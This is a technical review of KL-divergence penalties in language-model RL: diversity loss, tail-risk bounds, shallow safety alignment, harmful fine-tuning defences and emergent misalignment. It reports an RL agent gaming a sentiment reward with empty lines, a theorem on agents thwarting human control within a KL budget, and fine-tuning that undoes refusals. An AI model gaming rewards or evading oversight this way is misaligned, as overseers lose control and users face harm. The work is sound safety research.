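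| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Usual KL, all prompts | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL, mastered prompts | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon, mastered prompts | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, with 16 attempts, the usual reverse KL penalty did as well as forward KL, and both did better than no penalty. Forward KL's advantage appeared on other tasks, so it may come as much from less forgetting as from more diversity.

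Success within many attempts is also an indirect measure of diversity. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability P, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − P)^k, so a model that repeats one correct solution every time scores 100%. The test with five styles is therefore better evidence that forward KL preserves several solutions.

### Do the two papers contradict each other?

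The theorem and the experiments are compatible because their objectives are different. GX-Chen and colleagues analyse a reward and a forward KL penalty applied to the same prompt, whereas Li and colleagues never apply both to one prompt. On the prompts where Li and colleagues use the forward KL, no reward pushes the model towards a particular answer, and the optimum is the original model's own mix of correct responses. They describe this as a form of experience replay, in which a model keeps training on stored successes.

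Li and colleagues argue that the usual KL reduces diversity because it is mode-seeking and forces a policy towards one solution. The ratio formula contradicts this, because when answers earn equal rewards, the penalty favours the reference policy's full mix of them. Li and colleagues' coefficient of 0.01 may have been too weak to preserve that mix. They tried larger values, but above 0.02 the model learned the task no better than it did without a penalty.

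Li and colleagues' comparison can't isolate the effect of the KL's direction, because it also changes how the KL is applied. The usual KL was weighed against the reward on all prompts, while the forward KL replaced the reward on mastered prompts only. They also used GRPO's version of the usual KL, which, as noted earlier, is in effect a forward KL at each token of the policy's own text. The clearer difference is that the new method trains on the original model's text. A fair test of direction would apply both divergences to the same prompts, with the same reward.

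### Counting distinct solutions

d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid the problem with multi-attempt scores by using tasks in which a program can identify each solution as well as check it. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem: colouring a graph, reaching a target number by arithmetic, writing a function that returns factors, choosing steps to solve an equation, and picking ingredients that meet nutritional limits. Two colourings of a graph count as different solutions, while two ways of formatting one colouring don't.

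Their measure of diversity is the probability that two correct responses to the same problem are different solutions:

1 − Σ_c q_c²,

where q_c is the share of correct responses that give solution c. Ten equally common solutions score 0.9, and a single solution scores 0. Wrong answers don't enter the formula, so a model can't raise its score just by becoming more accurate. To estimate it from samples, the researchers take all pairs of correct responses to a problem and count the fraction that differ. If six responses are correct and split four to two between two solutions, 8 of the 15 pairs differ, which gives 0.53.

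For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, RL lowered this measure in 14 of 15 combinations of task and algorithm. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 factor problems in more than one way. After training with one variant of GRPO, that number fell to as few as 22.

Much stronger models also give answers that vary little. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a correct colouring in all 1,024 of its responses to 128 graph-colouring problems, but 95% of pairs of responses to the same problem gave identical colourings. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how large the model's KL divergence from its reference policy is, or how much of the lack of variety came from RL.

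### A strong penalty compared with replay

d'Aliberti and colleagues then compared a KL penalty with a method of their own. It stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and trains on all the stored solutions to a problem with equal weight, alongside ordinary RL. If the k stored solutions have probabilities p(m) with a total of P, the quantity that replay minimizes is, at the level of solutions,

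−(1/k) · Σ_m log p(m) = −log P + log k + D(U ‖ p/P),

where U gives each stored solution the same probability. Replay therefore minimizes a forward KL too, but from an even spread over the solutions found so far and not from the original model.

The table compares the two methods on two tasks, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and the strongest of six KL penalties (β = 0.3).

| Task | Method | Diversity | Success within eight attempts |
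|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing ingredients | KL penalty | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| Choosing ingredients | Replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| Solving equations | KL penalty | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| Solving equations | Replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

For ingredients, the KL penalty did better on both measures. The original model already had a diversity of 0.91, about the same as an even spread over 11 solutions, so staying close to it kept the answers varied.

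With equations, the penalty kept slightly more diversity, but the model rarely solved the problem. Both diversity scores are close to what a single solution would give. The measure also covers only problems with at least two correct responses, so a weak model's score comes from the few problems it can solve.

The formula for the optimum shows why a strong penalty needs a capable reference. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy's odds of a correct answer are the reference's odds multiplied by exp(1/β), which is 28 at β = 0.3. A model that was right half the time before training can reach 97%, but one that was right once in a thousand tries can reach only 2.7%. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a theoretical study of planning, finding that a KL penalty preserves diversity if the base model is reasonably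 capable, but lowers training accuracy somewhat.

Replay can preserve only solutions that the model has found, and it needs a program that can tell solutions apart, which nobody has for essays or advice. When d'Aliberti and colleagues weighted the stored solutions by how often the model had found them, instead of equally, replay produced about 0.3 fewer extra solutions per problem in eight attempts, with no detectable difference in accuracy. Extra solutions aren't always worth having, since a valid alternative may be riskier or more expensive.

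### When KL tracks diversity

A very small KL guarantees that the policy has lost little variety. If the KL for one response is K nats, the KL for two independent responses is 2K, so by Pinsker's inequality the probability that the two differ can be at most √K lower than under the reference policy. This bound is 0.1 at 0.01 nats, but at 1 nat it reaches 1 and no longer rules out any loss of variety.

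At the larger values that training usually produces, KL also includes the divergence that comes from learning to answer correctly. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time, using ten correct solutions equally often. If training makes it always right but leaves only one solution, the KL is log 5 + log 10, or 3.9 nats. If another model starts at 2% accuracy and becomes always right while keeping all ten solutions equally common, its KL is log 50, also 3.9 nats.

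KL is a fair guide to diversity when the reference gives many good answers, spreads its probability widely among them and is right often enough that the policy can still learn under a strong penalty. The task of choosing ingredients met these conditions. If the reference puts most of its probability on one answer, a low KL only preserves that preference, and a policy that learns to use the alternatives will have a higher KL. When the penalty is weak, by the ratio formula, small differences in reward can remove nearly every answer but the best, and training can also discard equally good answers.

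## Rare and unfamiliar behaviour when the reference is a learned imitator

Training can stop a policy from giving answers that the reference often gave, and it can also make the policy routinely do something the reference almost never did. If that behaviour is harmful, a KL budget of a few nats does very little to limit it.

Suppose a harmful event has probability p under the reference policy and q under the trained one. By the data-processing inequality, the KL over whole responses is at least

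q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

A policy that changes only how often the event happens has exactly this KL, so the expression also gives the highest rate of harm that a KL budget allows. The table shows this for an event that happens once in a million responses under the reference.

| KL budget (nats) | Highest rate allowed | Harmful responses per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000014 | 0.001% | 10 |
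| 0.1 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 10 | 76% | 760,000 |

A KL limit of 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, allows a policy to produce a harmful event every time, even if the event has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference. To keep the event within ten times its original rate, a developer would need a limit about 700,000 times smaller than the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed when training a model to write cheerful text.

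Whether a policy uses its KL budget this way depends on the reward. By the formula for the optimal policy at β = 0.1, harmful responses with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy would occur about half the time if their reward were only 1.4 higher than that of other responses.

Safety training rarely reduces the starting probability of a harmful answer to zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models, without any tricks to get round the training. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Another language model judged the answers. Some of those it flagged as harmful may be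 false alarms, but probably not most, since the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo 3 7B.

Angell and colleagues note that a one-in-a-million harm occurs about once a day in a model that answers a million queries daily. After a drift of 0.1 nats, the harm could occur 12,000 times a day. Small tests can easily miss a harm at the original rate, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

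Developers can measure such rates directly instead of inferring them from KL. Angell and colleagues sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weighted each response by how likely the real model was to give it. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is weak evidence about another.

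### Averaging over prompts

Averaging KL over prompts can hide harm, just as it can hide the loss of a fact, even when the policy has changed greatly on one prompt. Suppose that on one prompt in 10,000, the trained policy always gives a kind of reply that the reference would give about once in ten trillion tries. The KL on that prompt is 30 nats, but this adds only 0.003 nats to the average. A developer who measured KL on 1,000 random prompts would have a 90% chance of missing that prompt.

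Taking the highest KL over all prompts would expose the change, although nobody can check every prompt. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a stricter constraint of this kind, which limits the worst-case KL over everything the agent might observe. They argue that it can still fail because the reference policy is a learned imitator.

### A model of a person is not the person

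The paper's title describes the aim of a KL constraint, where "I" is someone the designers trust. Nobody can write down a person's policy, so the reference is a model trained to predict what people do, and its predictions are inevitably uncertain in situations missing from its training data.

Training a predictor to imitate a person keeps the forward KL, D(person ‖ predictor), small. The predictor then gives reasonable probability to what the person does, but it may also give some probability to things the person wouldn't do. Suppose it gives a probability of one in a thousand to deleting a file that the person would never delete. This adds only 0.001 nats to the forward KL. A policy that always deletes the file has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the predictor, but an infinite divergence from the person.

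Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal predictor, more data does not solve this problem in situations that are new in some simple way.

### The theorem

The predictor, ξ, is based on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of reasoning from evidence. It covers every policy a computer program could carry out. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length), where length is in bits, so shorter programs get more weight. The predictor then updates these weights by Bayes' rule from the actions of trusted people. After that, an agent takes over and tries to maximize a reward U, scaled between 0 and 1, over one long life without resets.

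Let E be an event that has never happened before and happens now, after a history h. Let ℓ(·) be the length of the shortest program that computes something, and let v be any level of reward below the best achievable (as judged by the ideal predictor's own beliefs about the environment). Theorem 1 is that some policy π earns more than v from then on, with

D(π ‖ ξ) < log 2 · ( d + ℓ(U) + ℓ(E) + ℓ(v · ξ(h)) ),

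where d is a constant. (The published statement divides by log 2, which is looser than what the proof establishes.)

The proof starts with any program that the predictor considers possible and adds an instruction: "if E has happened, search for a policy that earns more than v, and follow it." The added code is at most Δ bits long, where Δ is the sum in brackets, so the new program's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.

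Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so data about the person's past behaviour cannot change the ratio of their weights. The same is true of every program the predictor considers and its modified version. When E happens, the modified programs therefore have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and they all predict that the person will start maximizing reward.

The predictor must then give any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy gives it. The log ratio of the policy's probability to the predictor's is therefore at most Δ · log 2, however long the agent acts. The KL is an average of that log ratio, so it has the same bound.

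The theorem concerns high reward, and a separate assumption links high reward to harm. Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent can get near-maximal reward only by an unsafe strategy, such as thwarting human control and setting its own reward to the maximum. If so, the KL constraint fails to prevent that strategy even if the people the reference policy imitates would never use it.

### Why simplicity matters

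The bound is small only if the reward, the event and the required level of reward all have short descriptions. A sum of rewards is easy to program, so its description is short. The last term, ℓ(v · ξ(h)), is the length of the number that determines when the search stops, and we can choose v to make that number simple. For a history with a probability of around 2^(−1,000,000), we can use a power of two, which takes about 20 bits to describe, plus some overhead. A suitable power of two guarantees at least half of the best achievable reward.

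There will always be new events with simple descriptions. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof relies on the fact that reaching a particular time step is always unprecedented, and that some very large numbers are easy to describe. An agent can imitate the predictor with zero KL divergence until such an event, then use its whole KL budget. However, the proof doesn't limit the wait, and the next very simple event may come long after the agent has been switched off.

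The constant d is a more serious difficulty because it could be larger than the whole KL budget. Cohen and colleagues call it small, since it covers only the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But a budget of 20 nats is only 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text. If the added code took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, and the theorem would have no bearing on a chatbot trained with a budget of 10 nats.

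Spread over a million tokens from a long-running agent, 693 nats is about 0.0007 nats per token, which most developers would consider negligible drift. The theorem is therefore much more concerning for long-running agents with a per-token KL limit than for single responses with a fixed limit on total KL.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether a real language model has similar weaknesses as a reference policy. The base version of Mixtral 8x7B, a predictive model without post-training, wrote the student's lines in a conversation between a teacher and a student. An RL agent wrote the teacher's lines, with the same Mixtral model as its reference policy. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored the reply's positivity from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

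An ordinary penalty per token proved hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy with enough reward to outweigh the penalty, or the penalty was so large that the agent learned nothing. The researchers instead built a KL limit into the policy network, which blends its own choice of token with Mixtral's so that the total KL over the conversation stays within a budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

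The agents learned to leave the teacher's lines empty. The student's next line then tended to be empty too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The agents with a KL budget of 20 nats used much of it early on to produce the first few empty lines. After that, Mixtral itself was likely to produce more of them, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. These agents also used some of their budget to switch from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. The agents with 10 nats used nearly all their budget on the same strategy but only partly succeeded.

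GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time, and to those of the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations and kept the total KL budget the same, the KL per token halved. The share of empty lines stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, so a lower KL per token didn't mean a smaller change in behaviour. The researchers advise developers to watch the total KL.

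### What the experiment establishes

The experiment is good evidence that a policy can add KL divergence once, when it enters a simple pattern, and then add almost none by following it. It is weaker evidence that using an imitator causes the problem, because the 10-nat budget would allow any behaviour as rare as one in 22,000 even if the reference were a perfect copy of the people who wrote the training text.

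Cohen and colleagues answer that probably fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent is further from real text than from Mixtral. That is plausible, but they didn't check the training data, and web text includes blank templates and badly copied transcripts. They also acknowledge that one step of their argument remains untested. The theorem concerns behaviour that is simple because it maximizes reward, but silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward.

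The theorem also doesn't show that training would find the policies it describes. The policy in the proof comes from an exhaustive search that no real system could run, and Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute. An RL agent has to try a behaviour before training can reinforce it, as with the extreme responses in the heavy-tailed case. Silence was easy to reach because each empty line earned an immediate reward and made the next one more likely. A plan that earned a reward only after hundreds of unusual steps would be much harder to discover, at least for an agent that learns by trial and error and doesn't plan ahead.

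No later study appears to have repeated the experiment with a stronger model, or measured how much probability large language models assign to simple behaviour that is absent from their training data. Cohen and colleagues described all the leading language models of the time as KL-regularized to a predictive model. Many recent training recipes drop the KL penalty, so their argument now matters most for proposals to bring it back as a safety measure.

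### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". This requires a reference policy that never overestimates how likely the person it imitates is to do something. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021).

The imitator ranks its hypotheses about the person by weight. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

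Suppose two equally likely hypotheses remain. One gives action A 70% and B 30%, and the other gives A 60%, B 30% and a disastrous action C 10%. An ordinary Bayesian predictor averages them and gives C 5%, so a policy that always chooses C has a KL divergence of only log 20, or 3.0 nats, from the predictor. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lower of its two probabilities, which is 60% for A, 30% for B and 0% for C, and asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. A policy that sometimes chose C would have an infinite KL divergence from this imitator.

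If the person's true policy starts with weight w, the imitator takes it seriously forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, its probability for every action is no higher than the person's. The log ratios can then only be larger than they would be with the person as the reference, so

D(π ‖ imitator) ≥ D(π ‖ person).

Any policy that stays within a KL budget measured from the imitator also stays within that budget measured from the person. This removes the problem in Theorem 1, but the policy can still often do things the person rarely does. If the person does something harmful one time in a million, a budget of 10 nats allows the policy to do it up to 76% of the time. The budget completely rules out only things the person would never do.

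### The price of asking

In the example, the imitator's probabilities add up to 0.9, so any policy that always acts without asking has a KL of at least log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, at that step. A hundred such steps would exhaust a budget of 10 nats. The agent must therefore be able to stop and ask someone who is available to answer.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator's requests for help become rare. If θ_t is the probability that it asks at step t, the sum of θ_t³ over infinitely many steps is finite. In their example, the imitator starts with about half a million hypotheses and learns from an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, or in roughly 4% of the cases where a client needed a recommendation, and no client ever left. With the same settings, the theorem's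 upper bound on the sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is far too loose to explain how well the method worked in this small example or to give much idea of how often a real system would ask.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general, an agent that can make irreparable mistakes must either keep consulting its mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense, the rate of asking can fall to zero.

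The guarantee also requires the person's exact policy to be among the hypotheses, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. Nobody knows how to build the imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might replace the hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

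Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed a practical method along these lines. It applies when developers have k models and trust s of them, without knowing which. The method draws a response from one of the k models, chosen at random. It averages the s lowest probabilities that the models give that response, divides by the average of all k, and accepts the response with the resulting probability. After R rejections it gives no answer. The chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. With R = 4, if that average is one in a million, the chance is at most four in a million.

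In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources secretly encoded a card number in its pictures. The method never returned one of those pictures, and with R = 4 it never refused to answer. Long text would be harder, because even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long response, and the method would then almost always refuse. Kalai and colleagues only filter the outputs of existing models, so their results don't test what happens when RL optimizes a policy against such a reference.

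Even if the imitator were perfect, keeping an agent close to it would limit an agent meant to do things people can't. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants the AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another pointed out that people can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if some of the steps towards it would never have occurred to them. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above human level without catastrophe, but they offer no route to the best possible performance.

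## Safety training and harmful fine-tuning

A cautious imitator of trusted people is a sensible reference policy. Safety training usually starts from a much worse reference, a pretrained model that answers most harmful requests, so the KL from that model has to rise before the trained model becomes safe.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of Llama 2 7B on 330 harmful instructions, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, while the chat version gave none.

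By the data-processing inequality, a model that always answers these instructions safely must have an average KL of at least log(1/0.314), or 1.2 nats, from the base version. With a budget of 0.5 nats on these instructions, at least about 20% of the answers would still be harmful, however good the training, so a small KL from an unsafe reference suggests that the model is still unsafe.

### Where in a response the KL lies

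The total KL also matters less than where in the response it occurs. Qi and colleagues took a fixed set of harmful answers to the same instructions, written by another model. At each token, they calculated the KL between the next-token predictions of a model's base and chat versions, given the answer so far. For both Llama 2 and Gemma 7B, the KL was far higher over the first few tokens than later.

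Safety training mostly changed how an answer begins. Llama's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and such an opening usually leads to a refusal. When Qi and colleagues began the base version's answers with the opening words of a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. They acknowledge that Lin and colleagues described a similar pattern in 2023, finding that alignment changes few of a model's token choices.

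Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to refuse after the opening of a response. People who write example answers don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In RL, the reward depends on responses the model writes itself, so once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely gets far enough into a harmful answer to lose any reward.

The usual KL figure doesn't capture this weakness because it averages over the trained policy's own responses. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer once in a thousand tries. Further training that teaches it to stop and refuse might add 5 nats of divergence within those answers but only 0.005 nats to the average. A model with shallow safety and one with deep safety could therefore have almost the same KL from the base model. To tell them apart, developers have to measure KL on harmful text that neither model would normally write.

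Qi and colleagues then tried to make the safety training deeper. They fine-tuned Llama's chat version on 256 harmful instructions. In half the training examples, the answer began harmfully and then turned into a refusal. They also included ordinary instructions with the chat version's own answers, to keep the rest of its behaviour unchanged. The training sharply increased the KL from the base version at later positions in harmful answers. It also made the model considerably harder to manipulate into harmful answers, which shallow safety had left easy to do. The model became only slightly less useful, with its win rate in comparisons with an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

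*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from safety training in stages. Across three models, staged training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as much in total as standard DPO. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard DPO, so the difference extended past the opening words.

### Protecting the first few tokens

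Fine-tuning a safe model on harmful examples changes its opening tokens most, which suggests a defence. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the training examples. Qi and colleagues multiply the push on token t by

2 / (1 + m^β_t),

where m is how many times likelier the token has become than under the safe model. They set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. By the time a token has become ten times likelier, the push has fallen to 2% of its original strength at β_t = 2, but only to 89% at β_t = 0.1. The model can therefore change its later tokens almost freely.

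The table shows results for Llama's chat version, which gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time in this test before fine-tuning. The task scores measure word overlap with a reference answer for summaries and database queries, and accuracy for mathematics.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
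| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Fine-tuning on even harmless data made Llama less safe, though the same data barely affected Gemma. Constraining the opening tokens to stay close to the reference policy prevented most of the damage, with little loss of performance except in mathematics. Staying close helped preserve safety because the reference was the safe model. But the constraint only preserves whatever safety the model already had and does not deepen it if it was shallow.

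### Safety training that survives later fine-tuning

The defence also works only if whoever fine-tunes the model agrees to use it. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the safety training so that the model can withstand ordinary fine-tuning later.

Sabbaghi and colleagues first measured how far later fine-tuning usually moves a model. They safety-trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on mathematics with many settings. Safety and helpfulness both fell as the KL from the safety-trained model grew, although the larger models lost less. At about 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness nearly collapsed. A model fine-tuned beyond that point would be of little use, so they treat it as the limit of the drift that safety training has to survive.

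Their method, fine-tuning robust policy optimization (FRPO), looks for a policy π whose reward stays high even after the worst possible drift. If Q is the policy after later fine-tuning, the objective is

max over π of [ min over Q of E_Q(r) − β · D(π ‖ π_ref) ], subject to D(Q ‖ π) ≤ K.

K limits the later drift, while β penalizes the drift during safety training. Applying the inequality behind the square-root limit to −r gives, for every positive λ,

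E_Q(r) ≥ −λ · log E_π exp(−r/λ) − λ · K.

FRPO fixes λ and maximizes the first term on the right instead of the average reward. Low-reward responses count heavily in that term because later fine-tuning could make them common.

Suppose one policy always earns a safety reward of 0.9, while another earns 1 on 90% of its responses and 0 on the rest. Ordinary RL rates them equally. At λ = 0.2, FRPO scores the consistent policy at 0.9 and the other at 0.45. The difference matters after fine-tuning, because a later drift of 0.3 nats per response could raise the second policy's failure rate from 10% to 39%, while the first policy has no failures to amplify.

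Sabbaghi and colleagues compared FRPO with GRPO on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They adjusted β so that every model ended safety training about equally far from its reference. The two methods reached similar safety rewards, but the FRPO models refused more harmful requests after fine-tuning on general instructions or mathematics. They also learned the new tasks at least as well; for example, after mathematics training, the FRPO version of Mistral solved 56.2% of the test problems and the GRPO version 55.5%. FRPO also helped a model trained on mathematics keep more of its mathematics accuracy after it learned to code (64.5%, compared with 42.3% for GRPO).

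### Why a small KL can mean fragile safety

Sabbaghi and colleagues also varied the KL allowed during safety training. Among FRPO runs that stayed helpful and kept their entropy, those with a smaller β, and so a larger KL from the original model, had higher safety rewards after later fine-tuning. Their explanation is that a tight KL limit leaves too little room to find a policy whose reward stays high under drift.

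For example, suppose the original model complies with half of all harmful requests. Reducing that to 5% takes 0.49 nats of KL divergence, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 0.69 nats. If later fine-tuning adds a drift of 0.1 nats, the 5% model could comply with up to 17% of harmful requests, but the 0.1% model with at most 3.7%. The extra 0.2 nats from safety training therefore prevents most of the failures that later fine-tuning could have brought back.

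This evidence for a larger KL budget is limited. The comparison covers only FRPO, so ordinary RL might not show the same benefit. It also excludes runs in which the larger KL damaged helpfulness or reduced entropy.

FRPO's theory fits the experiments less well than it seems to. It predicts that the best λ is about σ/√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Sabbaghi and colleagues used σ = 0.07 and K between 0.02 and 0.3, which gives a λ between 0.09 and 0.35. The value that worked best, 0.2, falls in that range. But they measured K in nats per token, whereas K in the theorem limits the KL of the whole response. A 100-token answer that drifts by 0.1 nats per token has drifted by 10 nats, for which the formula gives a λ of 0.016. The advantage over GRPO is a real experimental result, but the match with the formula shouldn't count as confirming the theorem.

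Conservative offline training can also make reward hacking worse during later online training, as Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found in experiments with Qwen3-14B. Their paper, *Pessimism's Paradox*, challenges the idea that a policy kept close to well-supported behaviour is less likely to exploit a flawed reward model.

### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws also began suggesting self-harm in reply to everyday questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from a greater willingness to answer harmful requests, because the model misbehaves even when the request is harmless.

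Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty can keep the change from fine-tuning narrow in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). Soligo, Turner and colleagues had already used one for this purpose. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the earlier group's explanation for emergent misalignment is that a model's weights need to change less for it to become misaligned in general than on one subject only. In that earlier work, the KL penalty suppressed general misalignment, but it returned after a little further training without the penalty.

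Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four sets of subtly bad answers, covering code, law, medicine and security. They added a penalty to the loss equal to β times the KL divergence from the original, safe model on the same training examples. They asked the models open-ended questions on other subjects and used GPT-4o mini to judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers that were judged misaligned. Each percentage comes from a single training run.

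| β | Medical training: other subjects | Medical training: medicine | Code training: other subjects | Code training: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.8 | 51.7 | 4.0 | 51.6 |
| 0.01 | 15.4 | 53.4 | 1.1 | 52.5 |
| 0.03 | 10.3 | 52.5 | 0.5 | 50.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 35.8 | 0.4 | 25.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |

A KL penalty of β = 0.03 removed most of the broad misalignment caused by training on code and left the narrow behaviour almost intact, but no setting achieved both with the medical data. At β = 0.1, broad misalignment fell by more than 90% on all four datasets, but the model also learned much less of what was in the training data. The pattern was similar for the larger model trained on medical data, where the penalty reduced broad misalignment from 35.4% to 2.5% and misaligned medical answers from 64.3% to 37.7%.

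A company that lets customers fine-tune its models needs a safeguard that doesn't block what they want to teach. Kaczér and colleagues therefore measured how well models learned bad medical advice, although learning it has no value in itself. To test harmless learning, they made up arithmetic problems in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on these problems, but with the KL penalty at β = 0.1, accuracy stayed between 0% and 1%. The penalty did not reduce accuracy when the symbols had their usual meanings.

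The KL penalty did better in a more realistic test, in which the researchers trained the model to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored zero before training, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% with the KL penalty. In a separate RL experiment on school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty, and to 87.7% at β = 0.1. At β = 1 it finished at 61.3%, below where it started. A moderate penalty may therefore barely reduce how well a model learns ordinary tasks, but it can completely prevent the model from learning a task that contradicts what it has already learned.

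### The prompts behind the number

The trade-off in the medical results arises partly because Kaczér and colleagues calculated KL between the two models only on the medical examples. As with forgetting, a penalty calculated this way doesn't directly protect behaviour on other prompts. It still reduced broad misalignment, because limiting what the model learned from the examples also limited what spread to other subjects. But this indirect protection depends on how the model generalizes, and the penalty restrains the intended learning first.

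A penalty calculated on everyday questions would instead leave the medical answers free to change and directly penalise changes to the behaviour that should stay the same. Its protection would depend on how well those questions represented the situations in which the model could do harm.

Mixing in other training data can also help preserve a model's existing behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues' best version adds 5% ordinary instruction data, chosen because known misaligned models predict it much worse than the safe model does. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced broad misalignment by 94% on average and left the narrow behaviour almost unchanged. However, after medical training, 10.6% of the model's answers on other subjects were incoherent, compared with 0.5% under the KL penalty.

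Small differences between these defences deserve little weight. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that misalignment scores change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. When Kaczér and colleagues had GPT-4o rescore some of their answers, the scores changed but the ranking of the methods did not. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect is also sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With the lengths matched, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. The fall from 19.8% to 1.6% is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but a gap of a few points between two defences could easily disappear in another test.

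### When the reward itself teaches bad behaviour

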